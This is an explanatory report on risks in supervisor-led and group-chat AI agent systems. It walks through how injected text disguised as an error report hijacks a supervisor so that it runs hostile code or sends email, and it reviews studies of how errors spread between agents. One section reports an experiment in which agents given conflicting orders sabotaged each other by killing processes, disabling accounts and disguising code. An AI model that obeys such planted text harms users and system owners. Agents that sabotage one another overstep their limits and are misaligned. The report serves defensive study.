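# Security risks in supervisor-led and group-chat systems of AI agents

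## How supervisor and group-chat systems work

A multi-agent system is a program in which several AI agents work on one task and pass messages to each other. Each agent is a large language model with some tools attached. A company might give one agent access to its personnel database, let a second send email, and have a third decide which of the two acts next. Businesses commonly use such systems to manage data, and *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) lists supply chains, financial monitoring and patient records among the applications of this.

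In a supervisor system, one agent takes the user's request, splits it into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the results. Many papers call the supervisor an orchestrator. In a group chat, the agents write to one shared transcript, which every agent reads.

Both designs share a weakness because the agents exchange ordinary text, and some of that text comes from web pages, emails or database records written by strangers. A stranger can plant a sentence there, and the agent that reads it can pass it to another agent with the power to act on it. How far the sentence spreads depends on which agents see each other's messages.

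### Agents, tools and context

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when the program around it lets it call tools, which are functions that do things like search the web, query a database, run code or send a message. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the updated text and chooses its next step. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree, which increases with how well a system handles vague instructions, unfamiliar surroundings and little human guidance.

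A model's context is everything it receives as input at one step, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. All of this arrives as one run of text. Labels mark where each part begins, but no mechanism forces the model to treat a sentence from a database record as information and a sentence from the developer as an order. The model relies on its training to distinguish them, and it sometimes fails.

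OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with a single agent and add specialists only where the split clearly improves the system, for instance by keeping different tools or policies separate. OpenAI warns that splitting too early creates more prompts and more steps that someone has to approve. Another common reason to use multiple agents is to keep the main agent's context short. For example, a sub-agent can read fifty search results and return only a two-sentence summary.

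### Supervisors: calling a sub-agent or handing over to it

LangChain, which maintains the widely used agent-building library LangGraph, describes the supervisor design in its current guide, *Subagents*. The developer wraps each sub-agent in a function and offers that function to the supervisor as a tool. The supervisor receives only a name and a short description of the sub-agent. When the supervisor calls the tool with a query, the function starts the sub-agent with a clean context containing only its own instructions and that query. The sub-agent may make many tool calls, but the function returns only its last message. LangChain tells developers to remind sub-agents of this, because they often do the work and then leave the result out of that message.

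In the sample code, the supervisor's query reaches the sub-agent in the slot where a user's message normally goes, and nothing marks which words the human typed and which the supervisor wrote. The sub-agent's last message then enters the supervisor's context as the result of a tool call. Neither step includes a check on what the text contains. LangChain recommends the clean context because it keeps the main conversation short, and any protection it gives against hostile text is a by-product.

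Developers can loosen this arrangement by passing a sub-agent the whole conversation instead of a single query, or by letting it remember earlier calls, which it does not do by default. They can also run it in the background while the supervisor keeps talking to the user. LangGraph cannot discover sub-agents inside tool functions, so its usual command for inspecting a running system's state omits theirs.

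In a handoff, the supervisor gives up control of the conversation. OpenAI distinguishes handoffs from tool calls by which agent answers the user. A manager that calls a specialist as a tool still writes the answer, but after a handoff the specialist writes it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which publishes the Inspect framework for testing models, uses a different distinction. In its *Multi Agent* guide, a handoff differs from a tool call because the receiving agent can see the conversation so far and add messages to it. In LangChain's definition, a tool call changes a stored variable, and that change either switches the agent or alters the current agent's tools and instructions.

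The Institute's definition is the most useful for security because it specifies what the receiving agent reads. A sub-agent the supervisor calls as a tool reads one query, while an agent that takes over a conversation may read every earlier message and tool result, including a hostile web page that another agent opened ten steps before. OpenAI lets developers filter the history they hand over, so the exposure depends on how they configure the handoff.

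Some products combine a supervisor with a router, a simpler component that sorts each request once and passes it on without holding a conversation. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two modes in Amazon's Bedrock service. In the first, every request goes through the supervisor. In the second, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist, which answers the user directly, and only complex or unclear requests reach the supervisor. Safety checks placed only in the supervisor would therefore miss the simple requests in the second mode.

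### Group chats: the shared transcript and the next speaker

Microsoft's *Group Chat* guide for AutoGen, its older framework for multi-agent systems, defines a group chat as a system in which all the agents read from and publish to a common thread of messages, and a manager selects the next one to speak. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework implements this by giving each agent its own copy of the conversation. After every turn, the manager sends the new message to all the other agents, so that each has the full history before it speaks. Withdrawing a bad message would therefore mean deleting it from every agent's copy.

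The simplest way to pick a speaker is a fixed order, known as round robin. Each turn, the program takes the next name on the list, returning to the top when it reaches the end. Messages in the chat cannot change whose turn it is, though they can change what that agent does with the turn.

More flexible systems let a language model choose which agent acts next. In Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* guide, the model's prompt contains a list of the agents with their descriptions, the conversation so far, and a request to name one agent. The conversation appears as plain text, with each message preceded by its author's name and a colon. If an agent has posted the contents of a web page, the model reads those contents too when it chooses the next agent. Developers can replace the model with their own rule, such as one that makes the planning agent speak after every specialist.

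Magentic-One, which Microsoft released in November 2024, adds a task ledger, a running record that the manager uses to keep the team on task. Its current descendant is the "magentic" pattern described in Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). The manager turns the task into a plan, assigns work, checks a progress ledger after each round, and revises the plan if the team has stalled. The developer sets the limits, which in Microsoft's sample are ten rounds, three stalls and two fresh starts. Within those limits, the manager decides how the team gets from the goal to the answer.

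Magentic-One combines the two designs. Triedman and colleagues class it as a system with a central orchestrator, reasonably, since the orchestrator plans and delegates as a supervisor does. But Microsoft's *Magentic-One* page now presents that orchestrator as a type of AutoGen group-chat team. A system that has both a supervisor and a shared transcript is exposed to the security risks of both designs.

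Much of the attack research used Microsoft's *AutoGen*. Its readme now says that the community manages the framework and that it will get no new features. The readme directs new users to Agent Framework, whose group-chat, handoff and magentic patterns reached stable versions in Python and .NET in July 2026. Agent Framework still broadcasts every message to every participant, so the questions the research raised about shared transcripts still apply, though the particular numbers may not.

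### The system as a graph

Triedman and colleagues describe a multi-agent system as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows:

MAS = (A, C), where A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} and C = {cᵢⱼ : 1 ≤ i, j ≤ n}

The points A are the agents, each a language model with its tools. The arrows C are the connections, with cᵢⱼ running from agent i to agent j. When an agent acts, for example by opening a document, the system uses the action's output to determine which agent acts next and along which connection. The sequence of actions and outputs is called the action trace. It records the control flow, which is the order in which the system calls its agents and tools.

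Suppose an arrow means that text written by one agent enters the context of another. A supervisor with sub-agents that never talk to each other then needs two arrows for each sub-agent, one out and one back, which makes 2(n − 1) for n agents in all. In a group chat where everyone reads everyone, there are n(n − 1). With three agents the difference is small, four arrows against six. With ten agents it is 18 against 90. (Microsoft draws its group chat as a star with the manager in the middle, and as a diagram of message delivery that is correct. The manager passes on every message, however, so the agents read as if each had a line to all the others.)

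The supervisor design has fewer connections between agents, but text from the first sub-agent can still reach the second through the supervisor. This happens only if the supervisor chooses to send the text on and doesn't remove it when rewriting. Experiments are needed to measure how often both conditions are met.

Agents in these systems send each other two kinds of information, which Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data is the content an agent produces, such as "Mark works in Sales". Metadata consists of the status reports, error messages and progress updates that guide the system's next step. For example, a supervisor that reads "I could not open the file" may try a different agent. Such systems are useful for real tasks largely because they can adapt in this way instead of giving up at the first error.

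Both kinds usually arrive as sentences, which causes problems. In Microsoft's sample run for its selector chat, the raw result of each tool call includes a separate field recording whether the call failed, but the summary message that follows contains only the text of the result. Another Microsoft sample, for Agent Framework, ends the conversation when the latest message comes from the reviewer and contains the letters "approve". A reviewer who wrote "I cannot approve this" would also end it, so anyone who can influence the reviewer's answer can influence when the conversation ends.

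### One harmless task, run both ways

The example system comes from Naik and colleagues, who built it to resemble the systems companies use. A supervisor directs a database agent, which turns questions into database queries, and a messaging agent, which sends email. The database holds a public table of employees and a private table of their social security numbers, which the database agent can read only when the user is authorized to see it. One of their test questions is which department Mark works in. The example in this section adds a request to email the answer to the payroll office, so that it involves both agents.

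The supervisor starts with its own instructions, the descriptions of the two sub-agents and the user's request. It calls the database agent and asks for Mark's department. The database agent's context holds its own instructions and that one question, with no mention of payroll or email. The agent writes a query, the database returns a row containing "Sales", and the agent replies that Mark works in Sales. Only the reply is added to the supervisor's context, and the query and the row stay in the database agent's context.

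Next the supervisor tells the messaging agent to inform payroll that Mark works in Sales. The messaging agent reads this order and its own instructions, neither of which mentions the database or the database agent. It sends the email, receives a confirmation from the mail service and reports success to the supervisor, which then gives the user the answer. If S, D and M stand for the supervisor, the database agent and the messaging agent, the order of work is S → D → S → M → S.

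Someone originally typed the word "Sales" into a database field. The database agent read it there and wrote it into a sentence, the supervisor copied it into an order, and the messaging agent put it in an email. Each agent passed the word on as part of its own message, so the messaging agent received it as part of an instruction from the supervisor. No record of the word's provenance (where it came from, and so how far to trust it) came with that instruction, which does no harm when the text is a department name.

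The same task can also run as a group chat. The three agents share a transcript, the former supervisor acts as planner, and a selecting model picks the speakers. The user's request goes to everyone. The selecting model reads the request and the agents' descriptions and picks the planner, which posts a plan naming a job for each specialist. Every agent receives the plan, so the database agent's context now shows that an email will follow. The selecting model then picks the database agent, which runs its query and posts the result. By default, AutoGen posts the tool's output unchanged, so the database row itself enters every agent's context. A developer can switch on an extra step in which the agent rephrases the result.

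The selecting model then picks the messaging agent. This agent has the whole transcript rather than a one-line order from a supervisor, and it works out what to write from the plan and the database row. After it sends the email and posts a confirmation, the planner sums up and writes the word that ends the chat.

| Text | Who reads it under a supervisor | Who reads it in the group chat |
|---|---|---|
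| The user's request | Supervisor | Every agent |
| The question about Mark | Supervisor, database agent | Every agent, as part of the plan |
| The database row | Database agent | Every agent, on AutoGen's default setting |
| The database agent's answer | Supervisor, database agent | Every agent |
| The order to send an email | Supervisor, messaging agent | Every agent, as part of the plan |
| The report that the email went out | Supervisor, messaging agent | Every agent |

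Transcripts also grow during a task. In the first sample run in Microsoft's selector guide, which answers a short question about a basketball player's statistics, the planning agent's input rose from 161 tokens (fragments of words) on its first turn to 528 on its last. When the task ends, AutoGen keeps the conversation in the memory of the team and all its members until the developer resets it, so a message from one task can remain in the agents' input during the next. A LangChain sub-agent on default settings would not retain that message.

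How much agents see of each other's work depends on the framework as well as the design. Triedman and colleagues report that in all the arrangements they examined, including those with a central orchestrator, each agent could see part of the other agents' past reasoning and actions. A product labelled "supervisor" may therefore not isolate its sub-agents from each other, so one has to check what the code passes to them.

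### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the attacker

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them against the wishes of the people who built or use the system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. Unit 42 tested Bedrock for this, with the attacker as a legitimate user of a company's chatbot who tried to make it reveal its instructions and misuse its tools. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, document or database record and waits for an agent to fetch them while working for somebody else.

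Naik and colleagues show why an attacker might need the indirect route. In their system, an attacker who logs in without the right to see private data gets a database agent that cannot fetch the private table or detect that it exists. Typing a clever prompt into the chat cannot change this, because database permissions, not the model, enforce the limit. But the attacker can leave text in the public table for the agent to read when a user with greater rights is using the system.

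An agent that obeys such text is a confused deputy. The term, which Triedman and colleagues take from a 1988 paper by Hardy, refers to a component that has legitimate permissions and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In the example system, the person who wrote the database record has no right to send email from the company's account, but the messaging agent does. If text from the record reaches the messaging agent as an order from the supervisor and the agent obeys it, the agent uses its own permission on behalf of the record's author. An ordinary permission check does not catch this, because the messaging agent is allowed to send email.

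Using several agents makes the confusion worse because each one tends to trust what the others report. A supervisor has to rely on its sub-agents to report accurately on their tasks in order to coordinate them. In the attack Triedman and colleagues describe, a sub-agent passes on the attacker's request in a form that looks like its own output, which other agents trust. Using a malicious web page, the attack got AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT to run hostile code in 45 to 64% of attempts, averaged across models.

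This report follows their threat model, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker controls some of the content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a forum post. A stronger attacker may control a file already on the user's machine, such as an email attachment. The attacker does not control the agents, which start out doing what their developers intended, and cannot type into the system during the user's session. The user is the victim and has made an innocent request.

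An attacker may not need much skill to get text in front of an agent. Naik and colleagues don't specify how the text gets there, but they suggest two possibilities. A junior employee with permission to add rows to a public table could enter it, or a customer could put it in a complaint that the company's software automatically files in a database. Neither has to break into the system, because each is allowed to submit text, and what happens next depends on how the agents respond to it.

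## How ordinary errors spread between agents

Ordinary errors spread between agents by the same routes as an attacker's text. In the example system, the database agent might misread a row and report that Mark works in Sales when he works in Finance. The supervisor and the messaging agent would then pass the error on to payroll, and the system would give a wrong answer even though only the database agent had made a mistake. How often this happens depends on the number of steps in the task, whether anything checks them, and whether the checker has any information of its own.

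### How errors add up over several steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If errors at different steps are independent, every step goes right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 5% chance of error at each of 10 steps, and any one error spoils the task, it would spoil about 40% of its tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

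Now suppose that a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of errors. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 5% to 1%. The chance of at least one uncorrected error in ten steps falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, which is about a quarter of the chance without the check.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states a similar result as a theorem about n agents that work on separate parts of a task. If a final step only collects their results, the team is at most n times as likely to fail as a single agent. A supervisor that detects errors at a fixed rate lowers this ratio. In the example above, it falls from about 8 to just under 2.

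The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the supervisor is equally good at detecting all of them. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. An early misunderstanding can make all the later steps wrong, and a supervisor that spots a failed calculation may miss a false assumption. Later agents also sometimes notice and repair an earlier mistake, which the formula leaves out. The formula is best used to see how much a check helps, and it won't predict how often a particular product fails.

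### Why agreement between agents can mislead

Another way to catch errors is to give several agents the same yes-or-no question and take the majority answer. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. But if all three repeat what they read in one record, and that record is wrong 10% of the time, they err together and the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. The vote is then always unanimous, which makes the wrong answers look well supported.

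Most real teams fall between these extremes. If half of each agent's 10% error rate comes from a shared source and the other half is independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

Agents may make the same errors because they run on the same model. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects then hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. The votes of three copies of one model are therefore unlikely to be independent.

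Conversation can also make one source look like several. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an agent comes to adopt an error that its neighbours repeat, using the same kind of formula as the one for steps. If each neighbour who repeats the error has a 20% chance of persuading the agent, three neighbours have a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance, even if all three got the error from the same source. The formula is the same whether the error is an honest mistake or a false claim planted by an attacker. To measure the spread, the study put a traceable false statement into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In teams that work in a chain, the share rose in steps as each agent handed its work to the next.

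Agents can also lose a correct answer through discussion. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Over 400 runs per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a single forecasting case consistent with these results, in which one agent's correct minority view disappeared after the agents criticised each other's answers.

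### Comparing teams on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six sets of test tasks included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, so that a team could not do better merely by doing more work. One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set.

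In the independent team, three agents worked alone and a last step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised team, a supervisor directed three sub-agents for up to five rounds. In the decentralised team, the closest of the four to a group chat, three agents debated for three rounds and read what the others wrote. The hybrid team had a supervisor and also let the sub-agents talk to each other.

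| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error factor from the logs | Errors from miscoordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The numbers 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failure rates, which could not exceed 1.9 here because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks. Kim and colleagues also define a ratio of failure rates and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates in the table gives 1.18 for the independent team and 1.01 for the centralised one.

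The error factor is also only weakly linked to final success. In a statistical model of success, the factor had no significant effect of its own once the other measures of coordination were included, though it did matter in combination with the single agent's score. The test was unlikely to detect much of an effect, because the researchers used just one value of the factor for each arrangement across all six sets of tasks.

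The study's breakdown of errors shows more clearly what a supervisor does. In 15.8 to 25.2% of cases, single agents left out facts they had already established. The rate was 8.3% with a supervisor, 11.2% with debate and 24.1% with independent agents. Self-contradiction rates were 9.1% with a supervisor, 11.5% with debate and 16.8% with independent agents. Accumulated numerical errors occurred at the same rate, 18.3%, with a supervisor and with debate. So most of the benefit comes from having some agent compare the answers, and a supervisor is only slightly better at this than a group of peers.

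Whether the comparison is worth the overhead depends on the task. A supervisor raised the average score on financial analysis by 80.8%, because different agents could look into filings, news and operations at the same time. It lowered the score by 50.3% on the Minecraft tasks, where it split a job of three quick moves among a recipe researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, though only the crafter was needed.

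Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web research tasks. The centralised team beat the single agent with all three. With GPT-5.2, the independent team did 22.2% worse than the single agent, but with the two Gemini models it did 11.1% and 5.9% better. In this small test, the benefit of a supervisor carried over to newer models more consistently than the penalty for working without one.

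### Teams with one faulty member

In a harder test, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made one agent reliably bad at its job in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle errors, or intercepted its messages and altered a fifth of the lines by default. The other agents were not told about the errors. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

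Linear teams, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7% of their performance. Flat teams, in which agents talk to each other as equals, lost 10.5%, and hierarchical teams lost 5.5%. The paper's conclusion gives higher losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, but the ranking is the same. Performance fell most in programming (22.6%), where a wrong line often breaks the program, and least in translation (4.7%), where a slightly wrong word rarely ruins the result.

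The models behind these results are now outdated. In the hierarchical systems, such as a debate with a judge, a higher-level agent receives several answers to the same question, and Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to this. By contrast, a supervisor that gives each sub-agent a different job, as in the example system, has only one answer to each question and nothing to compare it with. The flat group is also an odd stand-in for a group chat, since one of its two systems had two agents and the other was a single model playing several characters.

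*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) found almost the opposite ranking. It damaged the messages between agents in five ways, and flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. In the sequential and hierarchical teams, a worker agent's evidence had only one path to later agents, and the fault cut it. The flat team had a second, direct path from the worker. When the fault came before the two paths divided, both carried the same damaged information, as in the vote where three agents read one bad record.

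Redundant information protected the teams in both studies, although the teams were structured differently. Huang's hierarchical teams did well because the judge had several answers, and the flat teams in *When Messages Go Wrong* did well because later agents had two routes to the evidence. A supervisor without that redundancy can pass on errors like any other agent.

The spare copy prevented many visible failures but left the rate of silent failures, which nothing in the system detects, about the same. In the runs where the researchers could compare detection, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time and hierarchical teams 94.7%. Of those failures, 51.6% were silent in flat teams and 18.1% in hierarchical teams, so about 17% of all runs failed silently under either design.

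### What goes wrong in practice

Researchers have also studied failures that occur without their interference. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven well-known frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. Problems of system design, such as an agent ignoring its assigned role or repeating a finished step, made up 44.2% of failures. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message or not asking about unclear instructions, made up 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the result.

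Human experts built the categories by closely reading 150 of the records. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model then labelled the larger set. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the percentages are likely to become outdated sooner than the categories.

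In one recorded failure, an example of misalignment between agents, the task failed because a phone agent did not pass on information that its supervisor needed, although each agent was able to do its own part. Cemri and colleagues argue from cases like this that better models alone will not remove the failures, because a badly organised group of capable people can fail too. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses that conclusion to argue for redundancy and consensus. These measures will help with errors that agents make separately, but much less with errors that come from one source.

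Some failures are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025), which reimplemented many of these systems in one codebase, examined why a system called AgentVerse did badly with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two of three test sets, more than half of the failures occurred because the model did not write its output in the format the program required, and the team never produced an answer. Stronger models presumably make fewer of these errors.

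Later work has found that the categories depend on how much the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep a private context, unlike the systems Cemri and colleagues studied, which shared an orchestrator and workspace. Some of the earlier failure types, including lost conversation history, do not arise there. Others get worse, such as the lead agent failing to ask for clarification, or a task's scope changing as one agent describes it to another. New types also appear, such as the lead never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs.

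### How a supervisor's summary can hide an error

Suppose the database agent finds two people called Mark, one in Sales and one in Finance. It replies, "There are two Marks. I assumed you meant the one in Sales, who joined first." The supervisor shortens this to "Mark works in Sales" in its instructions to the messaging agent, which cannot tell that this was a guess. The user knows which Mark he meant and could have corrected the mistake if he had seen the original reply.

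Evidence of the error can disappear even earlier, since the supervisor normally sees only a sub-agent's final message. If the database agent leaves the second Mark out of that message, the supervisor has no sign that anything is wrong.

Summaries can also make weak evidence look stronger. If a supervisor writes that "three agents confirmed the figure", the reader can't see whether they used three sources or one. In another forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents working in sequence produced a confident probability because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Huang and colleagues saw a similar problem on a smaller scale in code. In all six systems, agents that noticed a bug stopped noticing it when a comment beside it claimed that somebody had fixed it. A sub-agent's report that it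 has "verified" a result may well have the same effect on a supervisor that sees only the report.

Kim and colleagues, however, found that supervised teams left out fewer established facts than single agents did. Both findings can be true, because a supervisor that gathers reports from several agents can restore a fact that one of them dropped, but only if another agent reported it. Developers can reduce the loss by having sub-agents return the evidence along with the answer, but this gives up the short context that made the supervisor design attractive.

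### When each agent follows a different instruction

Agents can also do damage when they all carry out their instructions correctly but the instructions conflict. Coordination between peers is difficult even in milder cases. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes its test of more than 650 programming tasks that each need two agents to cooperate. The researchers picked tasks where the agents' changes were likely to collide. The agents could message each other, but they did not coordinate reliably.

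In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting orders. Each copy worked on a separate virtual machine and was told to rewrite one shared Python backend in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic let them run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models soon mistook the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's processes, disabled each other's accounts and disguised code as another agent's work. No attacker was involved, and no agent's instructions contained a false statement. Each agent saw its work disappear, drew the wrong conclusion about why, and acted on it, which gave the others more reason to conclude the same.

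The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, meaning that all the agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end within the four hours. In some runs, agents using the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, also forced the others out before reversing this and making a truce. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities.

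Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it chose the conflict and gave the agents unusually wide powers over the shared machine. The percentages therefore don't measure how often such fights occur in ordinary work, but they show that agents running on current models can turn an administrative mix-up into sabotage within a few hours.

A supervisor that had issued all three orders would have had the contradiction in its context before work began, whereas peers must discover the conflict from its effects. This advantage depends on one supervisor directing every agent. Two departments, each with its own supervisor system, could still send agents to rewrite the same program. Naming a leader also does not guarantee coordination. When Anthropic had larger groups of agents build a game, telling one agent to act as chief executive and the rest to take its assignments made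 little difference, and the games were poor either way.

### Safeguard or single point of failure

The case for a supervisor is that it can catch errors before they reach the result. The case against is that every task passes through it, so its own mistakes reach everything. The arithmetic shows how to weigh them. Take again ten steps with a 5% error rate, and a supervisor that catches 80% of errors. Suppose also that the supervisor spoils a share s of all tasks by itself, for instance by misunderstanding the request. The chance of failure is then

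1 − (1 − s) × 0.99¹⁰

When s = 5%, about 14% of tasks fail, compared with 40% without a supervisor. The supervisor would have to ruin about a third of all tasks before the team did better without it. But if it catches only 20% of errors, that threshold drops to about 10%.

Direct evidence on supervisors' mistakes is limited. When Huang and colleagues moved the fault from the agent doing the work to the one assigning it, accuracy on programming fell further, from 29.3 to 25.3 in one system and from 26.8 to 22.0 in another. The agents receiving the work tended to follow bad instructions because following instructions was their job. However, Kim and colleagues found that supervised teams doing web research scored 2 to 5 points higher when the stronger model was used for the sub-agents than when it was used for the supervisor. This comparison tested less capable supervisors rather than faulty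 ones, and the differences in both studies are small. The results do not support treating the supervisor as the only agent whose quality matters.

Some of the benefit comes from authority itself. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by 9.4% by giving a single agent the final say. But agents can also check each other's work without having authority over one another. Huang and colleagues studied a programming team with a linear structure, whose accuracy had fallen from 76.2 to 43.3 because of a faulty member. Adding an inspector, a separate agent that read and corrected every message, raised accuracy to 74.4. Telling the existing agents to challenge each other's work raised it to 70.7, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0. GPT-3.5 had introduced the errors deliberately, and many were visible in the code, so another agent could find them by reading it.

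A misread database row is hard to catch because the sentence "Mark works in Sales" looks the same whether it is true or false. In the example system, only the database agent can see the row, so a supervisor that reads just the reply will catch almost none of these errors, however capable its model. To catch them, it would need the row itself or a second query that does not depend on the first agent's reading.

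## How injected text redirects a supervisor

A supervisor that reads only a sub-agent's reply cannot check the reply against its source. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that a sub-agent will report accurately and that leads the supervisor to call an agent the user's task does not need. In this attack, called control-flow hijacking, injected content changes which agents or tools a system calls. Triedman and colleagues used it to get three popular frameworks to run hostile code.

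### From error report to order

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. The supervisor gives the job to a web agent, which opens the page and finds what looks like an error message in place of the article. According to the message, the article will load only after someone runs some code. The web agent cannot run code, so it reports that the page failed to load and passes on the suggested fix. The supervisor now has an unfinished task, an explanation for the failure, and a suggested fix, so it calls a sub-agent that can run code, and that agent runs the attacker's program.

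In this sequence, the web agent did its normal job of reporting an error and did not obey the attacker, so training it to ignore orders in web pages may not stop the attack. The supervisor, which never saw the page, received what looked like a status report from its sub-agent and tried to find another way to finish the task, as its developers intended.

In Triedman and colleagues' terms, the attacker steers the supervisor's next step by disguising data (the contents of the page) as metadata (reports on the task's progress).

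The code agent is the confused deputy here, and it treats the order as legitimate because it comes from the supervisor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the receiving agent's assumption that upstream requests are authorized as the condition for a confused deputy in any chain of delegation.

The example system can go wrong in the same way without running any code. The user asks only which department Mark works in. Mark's row contains a fake database error instead, according to which the record stays locked until someone sends a notice to a certain email address. The database agent cannot send email, so it reports the error to the supervisor, which tells the messaging agent to send the notice. Naik and colleagues used this method to steal private data through a database agent under a supervisor.

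### The hijack as a change in the action trace

For a task T, the action trace (the sequence of actions and outputs by which Triedman and colleagues describe a run) can take the form

τ = (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₖ, oₖ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, such as opening a file, and oₜ is its output. Each new action depends on the task and on whatever the acting agent can read of the earlier steps:

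aₜ₊₁ = f(T, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

The attacker can write only part of one output that the agent receives, such as the contents of a page it opens. The user sets the task, and the attacker can't change the models or the program around them. The hijack succeeds if a later action is the one the attacker wanted.

For the question about Mark, the supervisor (S) normally calls only the database agent (D), so the trace is S → D → S. After the hijack, the supervisor also calls the messaging agent (M), which the question did not require, and the trace becomes S → D → S → M → S. The two traces are identical until the database returns the row. A log that records only which agent called which would show the supervisor calling its own messaging agent, as it does many times a day.

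Language models generate text partly at random, so the same hostile page may work on one run and fail on the next. The attack success rate estimates the probability that the attacker's action appears somewhere in the trace after the hostile output enters it. A request for a summary alone gives the system no reason to run a stranger's code, so nearly all of this probability comes from the attack.

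### What the 2025 experiment measured

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with four models released in 2024, including GPT-4o. They placed the hostile content in local files, web pages and images, then gave the system a harmless request that led an agent to open it. They ran ten trials of each variant and counted a trial as a success for the attacker if the system ran the hostile code.

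The paper compares the web attack with two older kinds of attack. One asked for the harmful action directly, to test whether the models would comply with a plain request. The other planted injection templates from earlier research, which openly order the model to do something else. These templates almost never succeeded, while the web attack succeeded 45 to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework, according to the paper's summary.

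That range does not match the detailed results in the March 2025 version of the paper. The researchers tested AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent, and the averages listed for web attacks are 58%, 64% and 58%. Those are the averages for attacks through local files. The per-model results for web pages average 67%, 70% and 77%. For MetaGPT they average 48.5%, but the summary lists 45%.

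The correction makes the attack look more serious. On AutoGen, the web attack did better than the file attack under all three methods, even though it requires a less powerful attacker.

Ten trials are too few to measure any single variant's success rate precisely. If an attack works in 5 of 10 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. The averages are steadier because they pool results from four models, but the difference between 67% and 77% is still weak evidence for ranking AutoGen's three methods. The difference between succeeding in more than half of trials and in almost none is far too large to be due to chance.

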